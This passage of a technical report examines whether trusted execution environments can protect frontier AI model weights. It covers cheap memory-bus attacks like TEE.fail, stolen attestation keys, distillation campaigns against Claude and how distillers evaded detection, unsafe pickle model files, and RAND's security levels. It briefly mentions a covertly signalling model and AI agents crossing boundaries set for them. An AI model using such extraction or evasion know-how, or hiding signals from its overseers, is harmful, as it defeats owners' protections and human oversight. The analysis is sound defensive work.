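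The SGX processors that Intel made for personal computers protected memory better than the server designs do. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), their encryption mixed in a value that changed at every write, so the same data written twice to the same address produced two different ciphertexts. The server designs encrypt deterministically, because the mask T in the formula given earlier, c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a), depends only on the address a. The older personal-computer design in effect used T(a, n), where n was new for each write.

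The processor has to keep track of n for every line of memory, and it has to stop the host from restoring an old line together with its old n. If each 64-byte line needed an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would require

10¹² ÷ 64 × 8 = 125 gigabytes

for the counters alone, and checking them would slow down memory access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, trace the change to size. Intel wanted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and the server design gave up integrity and replay protection along with the changing value. Sakurai adds that performance was part of the reason. Large models need servers with that much memory, so the same decision that made confidential inference practical also made its memory easier to attack.

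Intel's encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. An attacker who watches one address for long enough can build a dictionary that links each ciphertext to a value. If the block only ever holds one of two values, the dictionary needs only two entries. The tag in cryptographic integrity mode does not prevent this, because it detects changes and this attacker only reads. Hiding ciphertext from the host's software does not prevent it either, because it still travels over the wires.

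### WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn an enclave's access patterns from the unencrypted addresses that the processor sent to memory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Companies that ran services on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and that kind of budget.

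The argument became hard to defend after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that broke SEV-SNP's attestation by making two addresses lead to the same memory. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) report in *BadRAM* that the attack costs about $10 in total and requires access to a memory module only once. AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses. Intel's server versions of SGX and TDX already had one.

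Two attacks followed in autumn 2025, both on servers with DDR4 memory. One of them, Battering RAM, came from the BadRAM team, and KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the hardware cost less than 50 euros. The startup check did not stop it because the memory looked normal during startup. The attack broke SGX and SEV-SNP, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it let the researchers corrupt or replay encrypted memory. An attacker who tampers with the memory hardware can therefore break AMD's rule that a guest always reads back the value it last wrote.

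WireTap, an attack by a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports just by reading the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at under $1,000, using second-hand electronics. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers called WireTap and Battering RAM complementary, with WireTap aimed mainly at confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly at integrity.

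### TEE.fail

Intel's newer servers use DDR5 memory, which neither attack covered. In October 2025 the WireTap group published TEE.fail, the first attack of this kind on DDR5. It again cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues consider it within reach of a computer hobbyist. They tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD Zen 5 system:

| Target | What the researchers obtained | What they could then do |
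|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a machine's attestation | Sign reports for software running outside any TEE |
| BuilderNet, an Ethereum service on TDX | Configuration secrets | Trade ahead of users without detection |
| Applications built with dstack, a kit for running containers in TDX | A pass from NVIDIA's attestation, using another computer's report | Run a notebook server and a language-model front end with no TEE |
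| Secret, a blockchain network on SGX | One node's private key, and through it the network's master key | Read data from the whole network |
| AMD SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding | Signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM | Sign in the guest's name |

The Intel machines had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to machines with all current security updates. A model owner who insists on the latest patches would have accepted these machines.

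The findings are little disputed. Intel credited the researchers and listed more affected processors than they had tested: the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). This requirement is a greater obstacle to a burglar than to a hostile host, which already controls the kernel.

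The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one. Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, where the researchers read them. On AMD, they took keys belonging to a program in the guest, and the poster reports no theft of the processor's own attestation key. The theft is still serious for that guest, but it doesn't let anyone forge attestation reports for other machines.

AMD's attestation keys have failed in other ways, at least on older chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret can sign as any firmware version, so old firmware can now pass the check that Meta added after its audit, which compares the report with AMD's certificate. AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed.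 That does not help an owner decide whether to trust a report from a Milan processor, so it is prudent to release no keys to that generation.

### What one stolen key can vouch for

A stolen attestation key compromises more than the machine it came from, because its holder can sign a report for any computer, including one with no TEE. According to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even processors from other manufacturers can then pass as Intel TEEs.

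This undermines every check in the key-release sequence, because whoever holds the signing key can forge a report with the measurement, debugging setting and random number that the key service expects. The service would then encrypt the key to the weights for the attacker, who can decrypt it. Reproducible builds, transparency logs and strict container policies don't help, since the software they describe never has to run.

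The researchers recovered keys, which are short, but did not show that they could read bulk data such as weights from the memory traffic. A thief with a working attestation key does not need to read the weights that way.

The loss can also spread when a service keeps one secret on many machines. In the attack on Secret, the researchers took one node's private key rather than using a stolen attestation key. Because all the nodes shared a master key, the researchers could then read everything the network had kept confidential. In a fleet of model servers, every server or group of servers likewise holds the same weights, so the weights are only as safe as they are in the least well-guarded building.

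A stolen key also keeps working after the thief has left, so locking the machine in a cage afterwards would not undo the theft. Elod, a customer evaluating TDX, pointed out in the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* that someone could take the key months or years before installation, for instance from a processor later sold second-hand.

### Borrowed GPU reports

NVIDIA's confidential mode does not tie a GPU's report to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. TEE.fail therefore did not have to break into an NVIDIA GPU. It used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and the verifier could not detect the substitution.

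Normally the CVM makes that connection when it checks the GPU's report. With a forged TDX report, there may be no CVM, so nothing enforces the check. A key service that examines both reports itself can't detect the problem either, because each looks valid and neither shows that the two chips are in the same machine.

The GPU's protection depends on the processor's attestation. If the GPU's attestation report identified the confidential virtual machine (CVM) using the GPU, that would at least prevent an attacker from simply reusing a report from elsewhere. A list of approved GPUs would exclude reports from unknown GPUs, but it would not show which processor was using a listed GPU.

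### What the vendors offered

AMD said in response to TEE.fail that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". Intel said the research did not change its position on which attacks are in scope. It also told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai also wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a thorough hardware fix is unrealistic.

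The vendors' position is consistent with what they promised, but many people use TEEs for something else. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is, so the person running the machine may also be the one with the most to gain from opening it.

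Intel has since added Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a machine. Intel presents them as a way to reduce the risk of physical attack. They help customers avoid machines that an attacker could open, but they do not change the memory itself.

### Lists of known machines

After the disclosure, several blockchain services began checking where their machines were or accepting only listed processors. Meta had already adopted a list of its own processors for WhatsApp's private processing. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple version of the same idea:

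1. The organisation that runs a machine checks the chip maker's certificate or the machine's attestation report, and reads the processor's unique identifier from it.
2. It signs a certificate stating that this processor is one of its own.
3. A verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

This check works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so a report forged with a stolen key still identifies the machine it was stolen from. If that machine is not on the list, the verifier rejects the report. Sakurai lists processor identifiers rather than keys because the keys change with every update to the trusted firmware.

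In tests on rented TDX and SGX machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a model server that fetches its key once at startup, but it could matter for a service that repeats the check on every connection.

Several other schemes serve the same purpose but have different parties vouch for the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes *Data Center Execution Assurance*, which combines the processor's report with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM) in the host. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes this as joining two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer's and the data centre operator's. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a standard format for Intel's endorsements.

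| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud companies only |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, or someone acting for it | SGX and TDX | No way to revoke a single endorsement |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and, in emulation, Arm's TEE | A prototype |
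| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | CVMs on hosts with a TPM | Relies on the TPM, which takes 300–550 milliseconds to answer |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Processors in a shared public registry | Costly checks, such as a visit by a member |

Most of the comparisons in this table come from Sakurai, who recommends a competing design. TEE Anchor is faster than the TPM, but speed matters little for key release. The stronger point in its favour is that an owner with both Intel and AMD servers could use it for all of them.

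### Revoking a stolen key

A list of approved machines doesn't help if an attacker physically opens one of them. The attacker can then forge attestation reports with that machine's identity, and verifiers will accept them from anywhere until the organisation removes the machine from the list.

Removing it can take time, because the chip maker first has to hear of the theft and then publish the revocation. AMD offers no way to revoke a single processor's certificate. Intel's TCB Recovery process, according to its *Platform Security Guidance*, adds newly signed components to the trusted base so that verifiers can ask for them. This suits flaws that an update can fix, but an update cannot fix the memory encryption. Sakurai therefore gives each organisation its own revocation list, which the organisation can change at once.

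Intel's endorsements can't be revoked for individual machines and last until they expire. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but Intel's tool sets five years by default, which seems far too long for a machine with access to valuable weights. An owner who runs the key service can avoid the problem by keeping a separate list of approved machines and removing a machine from it when needed.

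All of this assumes that somebody discovers the attack. Forged reports look like genuine ones, so the first sign of a theft could be the weights appearing somewhere else. Cameras, seals on the case and records of who entered the room are therefore part of the defence, since they can show that a machine should be removed from the list.

To guard against the use of keys stolen before installation, Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation data when it arrives. Bronk and colleagues recommend Intel's factory reset whenever a machine changes hands, because the reset gives it a new identity that no earlier endorsement matches. A report signed with the old key should then fail the ownership check, if the organisation endorses only the new identity.

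### When the owner of the building is the adversary

Every scheme in the table depends on someone's physical security. If a model owner rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about intruders, other customers or a dishonest remote administrator, a list of the company's machines is a good defense. To reach the hardware, the attacker would have to get past the company's guards, and the company has its own reasons to prevent that.

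The answer is much weaker if the company itself is the threat, since it signs the list and controls access to the building. Meta's users are in this position, because the public log of Meta's processors can't show them that a machine is still intact. Independent inspection would give better evidence. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's visits are a step in that direction, though each visit covers only the day it takes place.

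A model installed in a customer's own data centre is even harder to protect. The customer controls the machine and the building, and has unlimited time. A certificate identifying the server's owner would not protect the weights, because the customer could truthfully sign one. The model owner can send its own hardware in a sealed rack or station its own guards, but then it relies on the seals and guards at least as much as on the TEE. The published evidence gives no reason to think that current Intel memory encryption would keep the weights secret from a customer willing to open the server.

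### Changing the memory

One of the two remedies De Meulemeester and Wilke name for the underlying cause is stronger cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. It would restore a value that changes with each write and add some protection against replay, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Intel's tag is a partial step, but it takes up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, and old data still passes the check when it is replayed with its old tag.

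Software can reduce the leak in the meantime. Intel suggests adding random values to sensitive data so that the same secret looks different in memory. With 32 random bits, a block that held one of two values would have about 8.6 billion possible ciphertexts instead of two. Intel warns that doing this once only makes the dictionary larger. It says the program should choose new random values at every write, which takes extra storage. This is feasible for a few keys but not for every variable in a guest operating system.

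The other proposed remedy is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, so that there are no exposed connections to tap. This limits how large the memory can be, and nobody can add more later. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have memory of this kind, which holds the weights while a model runs, and none of the 2025 attacks tapped it.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the memory inside the GPU package, so only the difficulty of opening the package and keeping the chip running protects the weights from a person with tools. There appears to be no published attempt to probe this memory in a confidential GPU, so it is hard to say how much work it would take.

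## Where a model server differs from the programs that were tested

Most of the evidence on TEE containers comes from databases, web servers and small test programs. Applying it to AI models takes an argument by analogy:

1. TEE containers have failed in known ways while running ordinary programs.
2. A model server is an ordinary program in a TEE container.
3. A model server can therefore fail in the same ways.

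Liu and colleagues mention large language models as one source of the growing demand for confidential services, but they did not test a model server. A model server is a Linux program that makes system calls like any other. But a flaw in a container harms a program only if the program uses the faulty part, and it helps a thief only if it exposes something worth stealing. A model server is unusual both in the parts of the container it uses and in what it holds that is worth stealing, and only some of these differences favour the defender.

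### Few file requests, large drivers

Once the weights are in memory, a model server has little reason to open files. Most of Occlum's Iago-type faults involve file and memory requests that such a server would make rarely or only at startup. Replayed files are also less of a threat because the weights never change, so the server can check them against a fixed hash.

Some limits of the enclave containers would still affect a model server. Serving software that splits its work among several processes would depend on shared memory, which Gramine leaves outside its enclaves. Gramine also lacks the system call that stops the operating system from moving a program's memory to disk, but this mainly affects speed and does not expose the weights.

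GPUs make a bigger difference. Liu and colleagues report that neither Gramine nor Mystikos supports communication with them. A GPU driver spends much of its time operating the device directly, which code in an SGX enclave can't do. NVIDIA's confidential mode also requires a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The enclave findings therefore apply mainly to models that run on CPUs, such as the Llama 2 models that Chrapek and colleagues ran in SGX. For models on GPUs, the findings about VirtIO drivers matter more.

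Liu and colleagues' tables list 15 numbered flaws. Thirteen are in the three enclave systems, and the other two, the unchecked length in the network driver and the unverified mount, are in CoCo. The lower count for CoCo doesn't show that GPU serving is safer, because TBouncer tested CoCo's five virtual devices but no GPU. The study therefore has no evidence about the driver that carries the weights to the GPU.

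The WhatsApp audit by Hess and colleagues reported a high-severity example of the flaws that the extra software can add. The servers running models on GPUs did not verify the GPUs' attestation, a step that an ordinary database doesn't need because it has no second chip to check. Meta's CVMs now check the reports from the GPUs, and from the switches that connect them, before the main service starts.

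The auditors also found known vulnerabilities in two libraries that encrypt network traffic. Meta updated one but kept an older version of the other, because the latest version was much slower and Meta saw no practical way to exploit the remaining flaw. That decision may be reasonable, but Hess and colleagues warn that CVMs are more sensitive than Meta's other servers to attacks from software on the same machine.

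The audit also found that the guest kernel left open several ranges of input and output ports that a hostile hypervisor could use, including one for a keyboard. Meta changed the kernel to accept only a fixed list of ports. A model server needs very few devices, so its owner can also reduce this risk by removing most drivers from the image, which would be much harder in a general-purpose virtual machine. The remaining drivers are large and privileged, but there are only a few to review.

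### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

Many of the secrets in the earlier studies are small, such as a password or a private key. A terabyte of weights takes longer to move. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the transfer would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes at full speed. A security team that watches outgoing traffic has a chance to notice this, and it can slow a thief down by limiting the connection. That is a real advantage against an intruder in a cloud company's network or an employee acting alone. It is worth little if the company running the machines is the adversary, because the same company controls the network and does the monitoring.

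The size of the weights also matters less than it seems, because the host normally already has them in encrypted form on its own disk and needs only the key to read them. A key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is 32 bytes long. A leak of one bit per second would take about 250,000 years to carry a terabyte of weights, but just over four minutes to carry the key.

For the key, a model server is therefore almost the same as the programs that were tested. Researchers have repeatedly recovered keys from TEEs through ciphertext side channels and by watching the memory bus. There appears to be no published case of anyone copying a large model's weights out of a TEE.

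A model server needs the key to its weights only while it loads them, whereas a web server needs its private key for every new connection. If the model server erases the key after loading, an attacker who starts later can't find it. A server that keeps its weights on a disk encrypted with dm-crypt, the method in CoCo's guide, has the key in kernel memory for as long as the disk is open, so it should close the disk after loading. If a model is spread over several machines, the owner can also encrypt each machine's share with a different key.

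### Secrets that cannot be replaced

A developer can't make a copied model stop working, whereas the owner of a leaked credential, such as the Redis password, can replace it. Leaked conversations are as permanent as leaked weights.

If the host kept a copy of the old encrypted file, changing the encryption key doesn't protect that copy, because the old key still decrypts it. The old key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the model is worth stealing. Software patches also can't protect weights that someone has already taken.

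The permanence of the loss affects how risk adds up over time and across sites. Suppose that m sites hold the same secret, and that each has an independent chance p of losing it in any year. The chance of at least one loss in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐⁿ.

Ten sites serving the same model all hold the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one, whereas a break-in at one database need not expose others that have their own passwords. With made-up figures of a 2% chance of theft per site per year, ten sites and three years, the chance of at least one theft is 45% if the risks are independent. Real risks are not independent, since one hardware flaw can affect every site at once.

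The damage from stolen weights shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. For a developer that releases often, a new model is probably the closest equivalent to changing a stolen password.

### What the answers reveal

A model's answers reveal much more than a password checker's yes or no, because each is an example of the behaviour that makes the weights valuable. The service can't withhold these answers, since customers pay for them.

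In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that answers could even reveal some of the weights themselves. In the last step of a language model, the server multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh.

The result, z, contains a score for every possible next token. Because the vocabulary is much larger than d, the scores always follow a pattern that depends on W. With enough scores, an outsider can work out d and then W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this for two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

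OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. The method also recovered only one layer. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and d = 16,000, that layer would contain 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total.

Distillation copies much more of a model's ability without recovering any of its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach.

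Other American developers reported similar campaigns that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. It also describes how the companies avoided detection, for example by spreading requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and by switching routes automatically when a developer blocked one.

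These accounts come from the US government and the affected developers, who have a commercial interest in the matter. A developer can measure the volume of traffic from its own records, but it is harder to establish how much the answers improved a rival's model. The agencies' conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development is therefore less certain than the existence of the campaigns.

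No TEE prevents distillation, because the answers leave through the channel that the owner built for them. Even a perfectly working TEE would have sent the same 16 million answers to the same accounts. Google says that such attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, which is right in the sense that TEE designers give those words.

Confidential inference may make distillation harder to detect. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use. If a service hides prompts from its operator, the operator can't inspect them in the usual way, although it could run a detector inside the TEE. The operator can still check some of the recommended signs without reading prompts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. If the service also hides who is asking, as WhatsApp's does, the operator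 loses much of that information too. The agencies also suggest that companies share information with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers would give worse results to any honest customer whom the detector wrongly flagged.

Developers can reduce what each answer reveals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes before its final answer, and gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These figures can only cover distillers that Anthropic has identified, and developers can't withhold the final answers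 because customers need them.

Protecting the weights remains worthwhile even if rivals can distil the model. A distilled model is an imitation, and its maker has to pay for both the answers and the training. Someone who steals the weights has the original and can use it without limit, with no developer watching for abuse. Distillation does limit what a TEE can achieve, especially for a model installed in a customer's own data centre, where only a usage limit enforced inside the TEE would stop the customer from sending prompts continuously.

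### Model files that can run code

Loading model weights can be unsafe because some file formats can carry instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can run any code that the file's creator chooses.

Hess and colleagues found that two kinds of CVM in WhatsApp's service loaded their models from pickle files. Code hidden in such a file would have run inside the TEE, where the users' messages are unencrypted. The launch measurement covers only the program that opens the file, so it would still have looked correct. The transparency log included a hash of each model file, but only security partners who had signed a confidentiality agreement could examine the contents. The auditors pointed out that malicious code is harder to find in a model file than in ordinary source code.

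PyTorch, the library that loaded the files, has a mode that accepts only weights, but the production system did not use it. Hess and colleagues recommended turning it on immediately and later moving to a format such as safetensors, which can't execute code. Meta instead moved its models to vLLM, a widely used serving program that, according to the auditors, does not load pickle files. The auditors marked the finding as resolved.

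They had rated it informational, their lowest level, and high in difficulty. Those ratings make sense for a company that loads its own models and records every file. The risk is greater for a server that loads models or add-ons from its customers, because any customer could supply the code. An owner that loads only its own weights and checks them against a fixed hash faces much less risk, provided nobody tampered with the file before the owner computed the hash.

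A safe format stops a file from running code, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy. The same auditors worried about a model trained to signal certain words through the length of its answers. Its weights would be ordinary numbers, which a safe format would accept.

### Programs that the user does not trust

SGX's designers assumed that the owner of the secrets can trust the program inside the enclave. A user who sends private data to somebody else's program can't rely on that assumption, and the TEE does not stop the program from sending the data out.

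A two-way sandbox restricts the program as well as the host. The older designs for SGX mostly use software-based fault isolation, which inserts a check before each dangerous instruction, such as one that writes to memory or jumps to another part of the program. In several of them, a small verifier inside the enclave confirms that the finished program contains these checks before it runs. Users then have to trust only the verifier, not the compiler that added the checks.

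Liu and colleagues reviewed four such systems in 2021:

- Ryoan confines the modules that process a user's data. It is based on Native Client, a sandbox that Google developed for web browsers, and the modules can reach the outside world only through the sandbox.
- Chancel serves several clients in one enclave. Each client's thread has its own private memory and can read, but not change, a region that all of them share.
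- Deflection lets a user check code from an untrusted party against a set of security policies before the code runs.
- The original version of Occlum isolated programs that shared an enclave. It relied on MPX, a processor feature that Intel later abandoned, and the current version can't confine untrusted programs.

Chancel's layout would suit a model server well, with the weights in the shared region and each conversation in private memory. But its verifier and Deflection's shared a serious gap. Both checked indirect jumps, whose destinations the program calculates while it runs, but did not properly check direct jumps, whose destinations are written into the instruction. A malicious program could therefore jump past all the inserted checks, and Liu and colleagues warned in 2026 that it could take over the enclave. The missing check is not difficult in principle, because a verifier can read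 the destination of every direct jump before the program starts.

A program can also leak data through a covert channel, by hiding it in the details or timing of requests that look harmless. The 2021 study found a covert channel in Deflection that carried 3 megabytes per second, enough for about a thousand 3,000-byte prompts each second. The Deflection paper describes a protection against covert channels, but the source code did not seem to include it.

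Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, built a two-way sandbox for CVMs. They assume that the service's owner returns correct answers but secretly collects users' data, perhaps with help from the cloud company. The guest's operating system is also untrusted. A request goes through the system as follows:

1. A small security monitor runs inside the guest's kernel with more privileges than the rest of it. The kernel does most of its usual work but has to ask the monitor to carry out sensitive operations, such as changing which memory a program can reach.
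2. The user checks the CVM's attestation and opens an encrypted connection to the monitor. The service's own program never handles this connection.
3. The monitor places the user's data in a sandbox with the program that will process it. Nothing outside can read the memory that this program writes to.
4. While the program works, it can't make system calls or contact the hypervisor. A library OS based on Gramine handles its files, memory and threads inside the sandbox.
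5. The monitor sends the result back to the user through the encrypted connection.

Erebor's sandboxes can share large read-only data, which for a language model would be the weights. Sharing reduced the extra memory by up to 89.1% compared with giving each sandbox its own copy. On an Intel TDX server, Zhang and colleagues measured overheads of 4.5–13.2% on realistic tasks, including language-model inference. A service's owner can install Erebor without changes to the cloud company's hypervisor, whereas earlier designs for CVMs required such changes.

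The prototype supports only programs that run on CPUs, so it can't protect users of a large model that runs on GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also treat leaks through timing and shared processor hardware as out of scope, which would rule out the tokenizer leak.

A model owner may also want a two-way sandbox, even though it trusts its own intentions, because serving software is large and an attacker who took control of it through a bug could send the weights out. The WhatsApp auditors, for instance, did not comprehensively analyse the open-source software that ran the models. A sandbox that lets out only answers of limited length would make the weights much harder to steal.

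The program inside the TEE may also be an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses other software. Agents have already crossed boundaries that people set for them. A TEE is not designed to contain an agent, and it prevents the host from seeing what the agent is doing. Erebor would be hard to apply here because Zhang and colleagues designed it for self-contained services that take a request and return a response. An agent that browses the web or edits files elsewhere needs the connections that Erebor closes.

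## What the failures imply for serving frontier weights

A server that is secure against a criminal gang can still be vulnerable to an intelligence agency, so a model owner has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Most discussion of this uses the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them from leading AI companies.

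### RAND's five levels

Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- SL1 covers amateurs.
- SL2 covers professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3 covers criminal hacker groups, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5 covers most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

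The levels are cumulative, and the upper ones require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A TEE is one layer, so an SL4 system would need three more even if its TEE were perfect.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses. However, RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing, which it lists among the SL4 measures, would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

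Another SL4 measure is much harder to combine with a public service. RAND wants hardware to limit everything that leaves the protected area to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is

50 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes per second.

At about four bytes per token, the limit would let the whole installation produce 400 tokens per second. A single GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests produced about 1,800 tokens per second with a small model. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits work at all. The limit also wouldn't protect the 32-byte key, which could be sent out in a fiftieth of a second.

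### Three conditions on the TEE

RAND sets three conditions for using confidential computing. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must run only audited, signed code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

Current hardware does not meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs had no physical protection, and the chip makers still exclude physical attacks from their threat models. TEE.fail has since shown how cheaply someone can attack the processor beside the GPU.

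The second condition conflicts with a useful defence, which is to withhold the key from a server that turns out to be unsafe. The owner cannot do that if the only key is inside the server. Running the key service in its own TEE could meet the condition and keep this defence, because the key would stay in protected memory and the service could still refuse a request.

An owner could meet the third condition for a small program that loads weights, but probably not for the software that runs the model. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other code.

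RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", so a company could claim SL4 without it. But no TEE in the published evidence meets all three conditions.

### Work towards the fifth level

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. For serving models, it proposed a device similar to a hardware security module, the sealed box in which certificate authorities keep their most important keys. The device would hold the weights and run the model, but have no command for exporting the weights. RAND expected every production deployment to use such devices, including those on customers' premises, but knew of no example.

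*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements, published in March by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Its acknowledgements include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

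The draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network, each in a single building, rather than enclaves in the SGX sense. The surrounding network has no outside connection. This suits a company that uses its best model for its own research, the draft's main use case, but it offers no way to serve the public.

Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that can protect themselves from the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a processor TEE. They warn that a host could export data by combining several permitted operations, which attestation does not catch. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the processor outside the trusted computing base (TCB) and attests the order of the accelerator's tasks. The other, which does not need the chip maker's help, is to allow only a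 few large, verified programs on the accelerator.

Removing the CPU from the TCB seems well justified, because TEE.fail undermined GPU attestation without attacking a GPU. An accelerator that received its keys directly from the weights' owner would not depend on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption. It would still need physical protection, and new hardware takes years to develop.

Others want governments to speed this up. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme, and IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for a small pilot of secure inference to test its feasibility and cost. A pilot would fill a gap, since the published studies test components and no one has published an attack exercise against a complete frontier-model service.

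RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind a model. A TEE can do little to protect these techniques, because an employee can sometimes reveal one in a short conversation.

### Getting the weights into the server

The provisioning design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic moves a finished model from the owner's storage to a running TEE, and every stage has a known way to fail.

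The first step is to encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, which the key service holds. If the owner trained the model outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy already exists, and a thief who finds it can bypass all the later protections. The owner can destroy that copy after encryption or, more ambitiously, train inside a TEE as well.

The size of the weights also matters, because ciphers have limits on how much data one key can safely protect. AES-GCM, a common method, allows about 64 GiB in a single message, so a terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 messages. A fixed root hash lets the server check that all the pieces belong to the same release and are in the right order. Without that check, the host could substitute old pieces.

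Next, the owner has to put the key service somewhere:

- The cloud company's own service is the most convenient. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit one policy and decrypt the weights, and so could the cloud company.
- A service on the owner's machine takes that power away from the cloud company. The owner then has to write the attestation checks, and the WhatsApp audits show how easily even a large company gets these wrong.
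- A service inside a TEE keeps the key in protected memory, which RAND's conditions effectively require. Some virtual-machine TEEs lack permanent storage, however, so the service might have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

A TEE in the owner's own building would probably combine the best features of the last two options. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to start. This suits a model server because it rarely needs the key, and it leaves a thief less time to use a forged report.

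The third stage is building the server image. An attacker who controls the build machine can add a backdoor before anyone measures the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which SGX build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have altered them. They recommend starting from an empty image and adding only necessary libraries. If the owner can't make the build reproducible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this takes more work and gives weaker assurance.

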